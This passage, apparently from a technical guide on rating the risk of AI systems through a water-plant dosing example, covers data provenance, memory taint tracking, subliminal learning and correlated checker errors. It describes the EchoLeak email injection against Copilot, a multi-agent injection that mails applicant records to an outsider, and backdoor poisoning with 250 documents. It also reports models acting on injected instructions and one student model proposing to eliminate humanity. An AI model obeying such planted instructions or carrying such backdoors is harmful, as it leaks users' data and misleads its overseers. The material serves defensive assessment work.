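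One test before installation is not enough, because operators may check less carefully after months of good advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests inserting known errors among an agent's real outputs and recording how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so they keep the skill to spot mistakes. If the plant's operators missed 6 of 60 inserted errors over a year, their miss rate would be 10% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 21%). The plant would have to flag each inserted dose in the control software so that the pump never delivers it, even if an operator accepts it.

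## Checking shared data stores

An operator can refuse a recommendation when it arrives. But if an AI system writes its output to a database, people and programs may act on it months later without knowing where it came from.

Shared stores lead to wrong tiers because no single team sees the whole path. Suppose the adviser's team finds that the adviser can write to the plant's database but cannot command any equipment. Another team connects a dosing program to the same database, finds no AI in the program's code and rates the program as ordinary software. Both teams have described their own part correctly, but the adviser now influences the pump through the database.

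Many kinds of store can create such a path:

| Store | How an AI output gets in | What may act on it later |
|---|---|---|
| Plant database | The adviser writes a forecast | A dosing or maintenance program |
| Documents that a model searches | Staff file an AI-written report with the manuals | A chatbot that answers operators' questions |
| Agent memory | An agent saves a note after a task | The same agent, or another one, in a later session |
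| Log | A program records the adviser's messages | Software that raises alarms from log entries |
| Code repository | A coding agent changes a file | A controller that installs the next release |
| Public web page | A utility posts an AI-written notice | Any person or AI system that reads it |

Agent memory is especially prone to this because the model writes most of it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual process, in which software shows a model new messages and related memories. The model writes new memories from both, so an error in one memory can carry over into later ones. In one run, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Some agents also save skills, which are pieces of code they can run again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) considers a corrupted skill far more dangerous than a corrupted fact, because running the skill can act on the world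 directly.

### Four ways a record loses its origin

Suppose a faulty sensor leads the adviser to conclude that water from the plant's north well needs only 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre, when it needs 1.5. The adviser saves that conclusion as a note:

| Date | What happens | Source that a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The adviser saves the note through an account that five programs share | "plant-app" |
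| 4 March | A nightly job merges the note with two similar records | None |
| 31 March | A language model summarises the month: "The north well needs little chlorine" | "Monthly summary" |
| 1 June | A new dosing program starts reading approved summaries | "Approved" |

The note's origin is never recorded because the shared account doesn't identify the adviser. Giving the adviser its own account would fix that, and a digital signature would make the origin label hard to forge. But *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that a signature shows only who wrote a record, not what the writer had read, so the note also needs a link to the sensor reading behind it.

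A note can lose its label when the nightly job merges it with others. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports this fault in altk-evolve, software that stores lessons for AI agents. An early version rebuilt each merged record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers added a test to catch dropped fields. At the plant, the merged record should list the sources of all three original notes.

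Summarising is harder to fix because the model writes a new sentence, and no field from the original record is copied automatically. *Always-On Agents* finds that the dominant methods of condensing memory discard origins by design, so the agent cannot trace a fact to its source when someone later challenges it. The software that calls the model could attach to each summary a list of every record the model was shown, but this would cause label creep, where more and more data is marked as untrusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that distrusting everything derived from untrusted data could block much of an agent's useful work.

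The last loss happens without any change to the record. In March, "approved" meant that a summary was good enough for planning reports. In June, the plant let the dosing program read all approved summaries, including the earlier ones, a use nobody had considered when approving them. Each record should therefore include its source and what someone checked, and each reader should apply the current policy to those facts.

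Agent memory systems handle changes of trust in different ways. In *PerMIT* (2026), nobody can relabel a stored record. Someone has to view and confirm an untrusted record, which creates a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted. This prevents records from becoming trusted unnoticed, but plant operators also need to withdraw trust from a sensor's records when they discover that the sensor is faulty. *MoM* (2026) keeps a record's current status along with its history, and gave fewer out-of-date answers on three benchmarks.

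Deleting the adviser's note would not be enough, because the summary and the backups would remain. *Forget the Lineage* found that one version of mem0, a widely used memory system, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every action to the records that justified it. The plant could then find the doses that depended on the faulty sensor without reviewing every dose since March.

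### Paths that appear later

An assessor who classified the adviser in March could have checked every connection correctly and found no path from the monthly summaries to the pump. The path appeared on 1 June, when the other team connected its program. Nobody had changed the adviser, so nothing would have prompted a review of its tier.

A newly connected program can also read everything already saved in the data store. If the adviser has saved a forecast every hour for two years, a program connected today can act on 17,520 old forecasts.

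*SPA* describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep its details, but an attacker has put their own account number on it. Saving the details moves no money. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the stored number determines who gets paid. A test of Monday's session alone would find nothing wrong, and a test of Tuesday's session might treat the agent's memory as trusted.

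### Keeping labels between sessions

SPA, the system described in that paper, stores each result as a value, a security label and a short description. When a later request arrives, the planning model receives only the description. If the plan needs the value, the software retrieves it with its original label and checks whether the planned action may use it.

To test this, its developers split the 97 tasks in AgentDojo into sequences of two to five requests, with memory carried over between them:

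| Test | Label checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Sequences | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Sequences | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Label checks reduce the agent's completed tasks by nearly half, mostly because many legitimate tasks use outside data in a sensitive action. The checks had few attacks left to stop, since SPA's plan is already fixed before it reads any untrusted data. The attacks also rarely depended on memory, and only 0.6% succeeded even when the planning model could see the stored values. The experiment therefore measures the loss of completed tasks much better than the protection against delayed attacks.

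Plans could still use stored data when labels were checked. When an earlier request had saved the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them. SPA restores the label it calculated when it saved the value, which is a weakness for a plant. If engineers later stopped trusting a sensor, they would have to find and relabel the stored results that depended on it.

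MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system, adds a signature to each memory and records which earlier memories influenced it. Each memory has a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (arbitrary outside content). A new memory *c* gets the level

r(c) = max r(p), over all sources p with w(p, c) > τ

where w is the estimated influence of source *p* on *c*, from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold. The new memory is therefore as risky as its riskiest influential source. MemLineage then blocks sensitive actions that rely on untrusted memories but still lets the agent use those memories to answer questions.

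In one test, an agent summarised an outside document in its first session and saw only the summary in its second. Without a defence, the scripted agent sent an email it should not have. Signatures alone did not prevent this, because the summary had a valid signature but no link to the document. MemLineage kept the link and blocked the email. When GPT-5.3-Codex replaced the script, the agent took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Given so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

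Whether MemLineage keeps an untrusted label depends on how it estimates influence. The simplest setting assigns a weight of 1 to every memory given to the model, which preserves the label but spreads taint widely. Another setting uses a second model to estimate each weight. In a scripted example, the weights along a chain of five summaries fell from 0.9 to 0.22, so the fifth summary lost its untrusted label at a threshold of 0.3. A higher threshold would remove the label sooner.

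If no source exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the new memory as trusted by default. An attack succeeded when the agent saved a memory without recording its source. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded source, but it also blocks some legitimate reminders. An assessor should insist on the stricter setting and label as untrusted everything the AI system writes, to guard against the model's own mistakes.

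Recording these labels takes little time. Saving a memory took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved memories took 0.7, while a call to a large language model typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Enforcing the labels, however, can block legitimate actions. Ouyang and Hou tried 13 sensitive actions in which trusted and untrusted data appeared together, such as a payment with a genuine bill and an attacker's note. A rule that blocked every action once untrusted data was present allowed none of them to complete. Checking the source of each value separately allowed nine to complete and still blocked every value the attacker supplied.

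Files and code also need labels that last between sessions. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line tool for agents that stores a label in each file's metadata. The label remains after a command finishes, and every link to the same file shares it. Programs outside the tool's sandbox can change the labels, so a plant would also have to control those programs.

An assessor can also search logs afterward for lost links with NeuroTaint, an auditing system by Cai and colleagues. Among the agent frameworks tested, its detection rate was lowest on Mem0, where it missed three of ten real flows. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets, none of which tests the whole chain from an original source to a final action, so good scores on separate parts do not show that a label survives the whole chain.

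### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows how a shared store can connect an outsider to protected data. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak, and Goldman (2025) describes it in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

An outsider could email someone who used Copilot, which read the user's mailbox and could also read the organisation's internal files. Instructions in the email could lead Copilot to gather internal information and expose it to the outsider, without the user clicking on anything. The outsider had no access to the files, but Copilot connected them to a mailbox that anyone could email.

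Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and had fixed them by the time Aim published its findings on 11 June. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers had been affected and that it was adding further layers of defence. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

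Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, says Microsoft had already tried to block such attacks at several points. He blames a basic flaw in the design of agents, which process trusted and untrusted data together, and he expects a lasting solution to require a redesign. An assessor should therefore keep the path from the mailbox on the map even after a patch.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses EchoLeak as an example of an incident that investigators will need to explain. It recommends that companies keep agents' activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools they used. For a shared store, the logs should show which records an agent read before each action, because a log of actions alone would not lead investigators back to the malicious email.

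### A procedure for the assessor

For each store that an AI system can write to, the assessor should take these steps:

1. **List every reader.** Include every person and program with permission to read the store, even if the logs show that they have never done so. Search indexes, exports and backups count as readers too, and so does any process that uses the records to train a model. Then trace the paths from each reader to the actuators.
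2. **Require a label at write time.** The label should name the AI system, the time and the records the system had read. The software that supplies those records should fill in the list, because an AI system may omit a source. The store should reject any AI output without a label.
3. **Test whether labels survive.** Put a labelled record through every job that merges, summarises or copies data, and check the result. Repeat the test whenever someone changes one of those jobs.
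4. **Treat an unlabelled store as joining all its writers to all its readers.** If six systems write to the store and five read from it, the map needs 30 connections. If one reader can move the pump, all six writers have a path to it.

The last rule is strict because an unlabelled record could have come from any of the writers, and the dosing program cannot reject the adviser's records if it cannot identify them. Labels remove a connection only if the program reading the records checks the labels and rejects the records it should not use. Records written before labelling began are also unlabelled, so the plant should move them to an archive that the dosing program cannot read.

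### Whether the rule is too strict

Critics could reasonably object that this rule would put most systems in the top tier, because almost every AI system writes a log or a file somewhere. This is especially likely in an organisation that keeps its data in one large store.

However, the rule only keeps a system out of the lowest tier. Its place above that depends on the severity of the possible harm and on any gates between the store and the actuator. If the dosing program sends its requests through a well-protected limiter, that limiter also counts toward a lower tier for the adviser. A system whose records can affect only the office lights does not need the same tier as one whose records can affect chlorine.

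Organisations can also remove many of the connections. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a design that keeps each agent's memory private unless someone explicitly authorises sharing. If the adviser had its own store and only the operator's screen could read it, the store would connect the adviser only to that screen. Splitting a store takes work, but a high tier gives the organisation a reason to do it.

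These replies do not work for public web pages, because nobody can list their readers. A utility can stop its own dosing program from reading the web, but it cannot stop another company's agent. If the utility's AI system publishes a notice online, an assessor can at most rule out a path to the actuators the utility controls, and should record that limit with the tier.

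## Checking models that learn from or act on the output

An AI system's output can also reach an actuator through another model. The second model may read the output at runtime, as when a checker reads the adviser's recommended dose before the limiter receives it. Engineers may also train the second model on the output, as the water plant's engineers are doing by building the replacement controller from the adviser's past recommendations.

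AI output is harder to trace when a model trains on it than when a running model reads it. After a running model reads a forecast, software can label everything the model writes as tainted. During training, each batch of examples slightly changes many of the model's parameters, and the next batch changes them again. After 10,000 records, the assessor can't match a record's label to particular parameters. The assessor can only label the whole model, and that label has to stay even if the engineers later delete the records. An assessor who checks only what the finished controller reads may find no AI output, even if the controller was trained on it. TR 5469's usage level B covers this gap for AI used to build a safety function.

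### Subliminal learning

Filtering the training data seems an obvious remedy. The engineers could delete every record that shows a bad dose and train the controller on the rest. An experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026, shows why this may not be enough. It had four steps:

1. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher generated data about something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers.
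3. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait.
4. They trained a "student" on the remaining data. A control student received the same training on data from a model without the trait.

According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, student models trained on the output of an owl-loving GPT-4.1 named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. More dangerous traits also passed to students. When the researchers asked one student what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed eliminating humanity. The researchers call this passing of traits subliminal learning.

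In these experiments, the teacher and student came from the same base model. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, point out. Cloud and colleagues have a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount d from the base model, and that the student starts from the same base. Let J record how much each output on the training data changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's parameters by

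s = η JᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

d · s = η |Jd|²

which cannot be negative. The student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the data reveals nothing about how the teacher changed, and the subject of the data makes no difference. If the student starts from another base model, its J is different and the overlap could have either sign.

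*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that this guarantee covers only the first training step, and real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens in later steps, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no assigned meaning. The student was trained only to copy the three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it then identified 55% of real digits correctly. Its training steps overlapped only very slightly with the direction for learning digits, but the overlap was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, but the student copied the spare outputs just as well.

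### What passes, and when

Dubiński and colleagues found that more than simple preferences can pass this way:

| Trait | Student's training data | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game | Number sequences | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Predicting a small random network (share of variance explained) | Word lists and unrelated answers | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |

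The researchers also trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. No student matched its teacher. The random-network skill transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A student trained on the words alone learned only the answer format.

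Other results from 2026 show that the effect varies with the model and the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirms the effect in a Qwen model but finds it weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. One Qwen student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control, but students became less likely to name some animals that their teachers favoured. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its new training tasks, though in one of them a preference for whales transferred almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did.

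Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the most sceptical finding in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the originals unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with matching instructions and 12.9% with none, close to the 8.9% before training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no effect in three language models when they trained every parameter.

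These limits make accidental transfer less likely, but an assessor cannot rely on them to rule it out. LoRA is common because it takes little compute, and a plant would probably use the same standing instructions in training and in service.

### Why a content filter is not a gate here

A content filter checks the data's explicit content, which in these experiments has no reference to the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from the control's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

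Suppose the plant's engineers fine-tune a controller on the adviser's maintenance summaries after deleting every mention of chlorine. If the adviser tends to set doses too low and both models come from the same base, the controller could still pick up that tendency. Nobody has shown this happening at a plant, but a filter finding nothing would not be evidence that it hadn't happened. Filtering is still useful because it removes bad examples that the controller would otherwise copy directly.

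Rewriting the data, like filtering it, can fail to remove the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in the original setting. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a modified form of the effect survived both paraphrasing by another model and filtering by a model told exactly what to look for.

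### How few documents can matter

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) undermines the case for dismissing a training path because AI outputs make up a tiny share of the data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added a fixed number of malicious documents to the training data, meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

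The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In smaller experiments on models that had already been trained, the number of malicious examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

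Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching language, and not whether those behaviours would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language switching. Their documents were also designed to have an effect, so 250 ordinary mistakes by the adviser would not necessarily do the same. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack depended on the percentage of affected data, not the count. An assessor therefore has no safe threshold for either the count or the percentage, and should keep the path on the map however small the share of affected data.

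### Models that check one another

The other route is through models that read an output and act on it. Suppose the plant has one model plan a dose change, a second check the plan and a third carry it out. If a technician's note gives a chlorine reading in an unusual unit, the planner may misread it, and a checker built on a similar model may make the same mistake and approve the plan.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors tend to coincide, especially if the models share a developer or base architecture. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, so replacing both the planner and the checker with better ones could leave fewer errors but make the checker worse at catching those that remain. Using a checker from another vendor may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different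 kind of automated judge from other vendors and found that both made errors in many of the same cases.

Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and calculated that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for n judges with an average correlation of ρ gives the same answer:

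n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only about 4.6.

Agreement between two models therefore cannot show whether both are right or both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) exposes some of these errors by giving a model a claim and its exact opposite separately. A checker that accepts both "2.8 is a safe dose today" and "2.8 is not a safe dose today" must be wrong about one of them. This test misses a checker that gets both claims wrong, so the assessor also needs cases with known answers. Those cases should include the planner's own past mistakes, because a checker that catches 95% of errors in general may catch a much smaller share of the errors made by a model similar to itself.

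### Separate channels for instructions and data

Models that work together can also pass on an attack that each would resist alone. CaMeL fixes a single agent's program before the agent reads untrusted data, but in a group each agent treats the agent that calls it as its user. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show what can go wrong with three agents, each protected by CaMeL:

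1. A user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack.
2. The first agent fetches the applicants' records from a database, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to email them to an outsider.
3. A coordinating agent summarises the records and puts the summary, with the hidden instruction, into its request to a third agent.
4. The third agent's planner reads the whole request as its user's words and adds the email to its program.

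The first two agents followed their plans exactly. The text changed from data to instruction only when it passed from one agent to the next.

Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, gives each request one channel for instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and another for data, which is held in variables the planner cannot read, much as in FIDES. The software refuses any instruction that depends on what a tool returned, and it keeps a record of each value's source as values move between agents. Zhou and Zhang note that such controls work only as long as sources stay identifiable at every boundary.

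To test it, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in AgentDojo among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately. The attacks that got past CaMeL in that setup had all crossed between agents in the way just described. No attacks succeeded with multi-CaMeL.

The protection makes the agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. A plant operator would worry that when an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. The calling agent then carried on because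 it had fixed its plan in advance.

For assigning risk tiers, multi-CaMeL is better at tracing influence than at ruling it out. Untrusted data can still decide which branch of a plan runs, so a false reading could select "raise the dose" over "hold". Like CaMeL, the software fails to track some implicit flows, and the design covers only groups in which each agent takes requests from a single parent. The instructions that multi-CaMeL treats as trusted also count as tainted for an assessor, as do the programs that CaMeL's planner writes. The assessor should therefore rate the whole group of agents together, as the European Commission's draft does with combined systems.

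### What an assessor can do

The assessor should first ask for a record of each model's training that names the base model, every AI system whose outputs the developers used, and how much of the data came from each. The record should also show whether the model learned from another model's text or from its probabilities, since some traits passed only through the probabilities. If the record is missing, the assessor should assume a path to the model from any AI system whose outputs the developers could have used. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such records with audits of the finished model, because none of the 11 data filters and other defences they tried reliably stopped their attack.

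The most direct test is to train the model with and without the data and compare the results. The engineers could train five controllers on the adviser's records and five on the same number of records from human operators, all from the same base model, then run all ten through the same simulated days. Suppose the first group requests 1.62 milligrams per litre on average and the second 1.50. If controllers within each group differ by only 0.02, the adviser's records almost certainly caused the gap, but if they differ by 0.15, ten controllers are too few to tell.

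Even a good comparison finds only the behaviour that the test brings out. A tester who gave the French-speaking student only men's names would have found nothing wrong. The simulated days should therefore include rare conditions, such as floods and faulty sensors, and the controllers should run with the same standing instructions they have in service. Training twice is practical for a small controller or a round of fine-tuning, but few organisations could afford to do it for a large language model trained from scratch.

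Training-data attribution tries to avoid the second training run. It estimates how a model's behaviour would change if a given example had been missing or had counted for less. An exact answer would mean retraining without each example in turn, so most methods use an approximation called an influence function:

I(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

Here z is a training example and q is a query that shows the behaviour of interest. Each ∇L is the direction in parameter space that most affects how well the model predicts z or q, and H adjusts for how sharply the model's error changes in different directions. An example scores highly if learning it would push the model towards the behaviour in q.

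These estimates are not yet accurate enough to show that a path is safe. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested them on number sequences from teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, using three models and three animals for each. For a preference for dogs in a Qwen model, the 30% of sequences that the best method ranked highest produced the whole effect. The method worked much less well for elephants in the same model. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, its ranking of whole sequences had no detectable value, and Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why.

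Attribution also requires a query, so the assessor has to know which behaviour to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method for finding and preventing transfer that does not require specifying the trait, though its experiments concern preferences for animals. For now, an assessor can use attribution to choose which records to leave out of a comparison, but a low attribution score does not justify skipping the comparison.

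Finally, the plant could build the replacement controller on a base model unrelated to the adviser's. Subliminal learning usually depends on the two models sharing a base model, and choosing a different one adds little work if the engineers decide early. The controller could still copy bad doses that appear openly in the records. It could also still pick up hidden traits, since Draganov and colleagues' attack passed from one company's model to another's. An unrelated base model is a sensible precaution for a controller in a higher tier, but the adviser can still affect the pump through that controller.

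If this rule applied to every source of training data, almost every language model would count as tainted, because the public web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. An assessor cannot trace all of that text. A workable compromise is to draw a path for every AI system whose outputs the developers knowingly used or could have excluded, and to record the rest as an unknown influence on the model. The assessor can't use that unknown influence to decide which other AI system deserves a higher tier, but it is a reason to test the controller itself before connecting it to the pump.

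## Measuring the remaining influence and assigning a tier

A useful adviser cannot meet strict noninterference, so the assessor has to measure how much influence remains after every gate and weigh it against the harm the actuator could do.

### Influence as the effect of setting an output

Let H be the event that a harmful command reaches the pump. The influence of an output y, compared with a harmless output y₀, is

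P(H | do(Y = y)) − P(H | do(Y = y₀))

The do-operator is Pearl's notation for forcing a variable to a chosen value. Here, the assessor makes the adviser recommend y, whatever it would otherwise have recommended, and records how often a harmful command follows. The assessor then does the same with y₀ and subtracts the second rate from the first.

Logs give only P(H | Y = y), the share of commands that were harmful when the adviser recommended y. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, note that this matches the result of an intervention only if the recommendation and the harmful command have no common cause. A control loop creates a further mismatch because the pump's dose changes the chlorine reading that the adviser receives. *Directed Information* (2026) shows that, for processes running over time, the average gap between observing an input and setting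 it equals the information that flows back to that input, which at the plant is the information flowing from the pump to the adviser.

An average can also hide influence completely. Suppose an AI system can send a valve the command "switch", which opens it if shut and shuts it if open. If the valve is equally likely to start in either position, it ends up open half the time whether or not the system sends the command. The average effect is zero, even though the command changes the valve's position every time. The assessor should therefore measure influence separately in each operating condition and keep the largest result.

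Redundant paths cause a similar error. Janzing and colleagues point out that a set of connections can carry influence even when none of them does alone. Cai and colleagues' auditing system replaces suspect sources one at a time, so it could miss the influence of two stored notes that contain the same wrong dose.

### Counting bits

Quantitative information flow measures influence in bits. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, use it to measure what they call contamination, the amount of information about untrusted inputs that reaches trusted outputs. They have in mind systems that may safely combine trusted and untrusted sensors, provided the untrusted ones cannot corrupt the result too much. For the plant, contamination is

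I(Y; A | X)

where Y is the adviser's output, A is the command to the pump and X is everything the adviser cannot affect. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that the command reveals about the adviser's output to someone who already knows X. The "switch" command scores one full bit on this measure if the system sends it half the time, although its average effect is zero.

Mutual information depends on how often the adviser sends each output. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of outputs could produce. Janzing and colleagues call mutual information the factual influence and capacity the potential influence. They prefer the factual measure, partly because capacity can depend on rare inputs that are hard to study with sparse data. Potential influence is better for setting tiers because a faulty update could make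 a rare output common.

Capacity and average flow can differ greatly. *NIFuzz* (2025) analyses a short program that can return any of four values, depending on a secret, when its public input is a multiple of four. The program's capacity is two bits, but its average flow is 0.5 bits, and only about 0.0013 bits if the calculation ignores the public input. An assessor who averaged over all conditions could dismiss a path that allows strong influence under some of them.

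Capacity is easy to bound when a gate offers a fixed list of choices, as with the four-option form and its limit of two bits. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, extends that limit to everything after the form. If F is the option chosen and the adviser affects the pump only through F, then

I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; F) ≤ 2 bits

Later steps can lose information about the adviser's output but cannot add any. The limit is per submission, so 100 submissions a day could carry 200 bits. It does not hold if the adviser has another path to the pump, such as write access to the limiter's settings.

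One bit can be enough to open a valve, so a channel that carries few bits, or even a tiny fraction of one, can still be dangerous. Suppose a gate blocks 999 of every 1,000 "open" signals, and the valve never opens without one. The gate's capacity is about 0.0005 bits per signal, but a system that sent "open" 100 times a day would still open the valve about once every ten days. The same system may send thousands of bits to an archive that nobody reads without harming anyone.

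Measuring influence in bits is useful for proving that a path carries none, or for finding the path's narrowest point. A tier also has to reflect what the actuator does with the bits, so it should depend on the probability and severity of harm.

### The water plant in numbers

Suppose the adviser makes 100 dose recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Operators pass 30% of the dangerous ones, and the limiter misses 1% of those. The limiter never exceeds its maximum, but it can miss a dangerous request when unusual water makes a dose within its normal range unsafe. The chance that any one recommendation leads to a harmful dose is

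0.001 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.000003

or 3 in a million. Over 36,500 recommendations a year, that comes to about 0.11 harmful events, or one every nine years.

Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider can make a system look safer by calculating the probability of harm per interaction instead of per year. For this plant, three in a million per interaction is the same risk as one event every nine years on average, or about an 89% chance of at least one event over 20 years. The assessor should fix the period in advance and use it for every system.

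The multiplication is valid only if the 1% applies to recommendations that operators have already passed. Testing the limiter on random dangerous doses might give a different figure, because operators tend to reject absurd doses and pass plausible ones, which are also harder for a limiter to catch.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a formula for two imperfect checks that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad cases. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

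p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the result for independent checks, and the second is the effect of the correlation. The total cannot exceed the smaller miss rate. In the paper's example, checks that miss 10% and 5% would together miss 0.5% if independent, but could miss as much as 5%. The paper reports a measured correlation of 0.25 between the errors of pairs of language models judging the same claims. At that correlation, the two checks would together miss about 2.1%, or about four times the independent figure.

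The table applies the formula to the plant and adds a case in which the adviser can write to the database that holds the dose limits. We assume that if the adviser corrupts those limits, the limiter misses half of the dangerous requests that reach it.

| Relation between the gates | Harmful doses per million recommendations | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and limiter miss independently | 3 | 0.11 |
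| Their misses have a correlation of 0.1 | 7.6 | 0.28 |
| Operators pass everything the limiter would miss | 10 | 0.37 |
| Adviser has corrupted the limits | 150 | 5.5 |

With the miss rates fixed at 30% and 1%, even the worst possible overlap only roughly triples the risk. Corrupting the limits multiplies it by 50 because it raises the limiter's miss rate. Even one week with corrupted limits would roughly double the expected number of events for the year.

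### When one fault defeats several gates

When one fault defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If the database also supplies the readings on the operators' screen, a bad write could both mislead the operators and disable the limiter. If operators then passed 90% of dangerous recommendations instead of 30%, the expected number of harmful events would be about 16 a year, although the diagram would still show two gates on the path.

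*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Its basic calculation multiplies the layers' miss rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this condition matters. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent. If they always failed in the same cases, they would fail together 10% of the time, and the last nine would add no protection.

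Safety engineers have tried to measure the dependence between real components. A common method, the beta-factor model, divides a component's failures into those that are independent and those with a shared cause, and β is the fraction with a shared cause. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They suggested β values from 11% to 20% for the main kinds of safety equipment, such as valves and gas detectors. An industry handbook had used 5% to 7%, so earlier reliability calculations may have been too optimistic.

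Suppose the plant installs a second limiter of the same design, and each misses 1% of dangerous requests. With independent failures, both would miss 0.01%. With β at 12%, the share that both miss is

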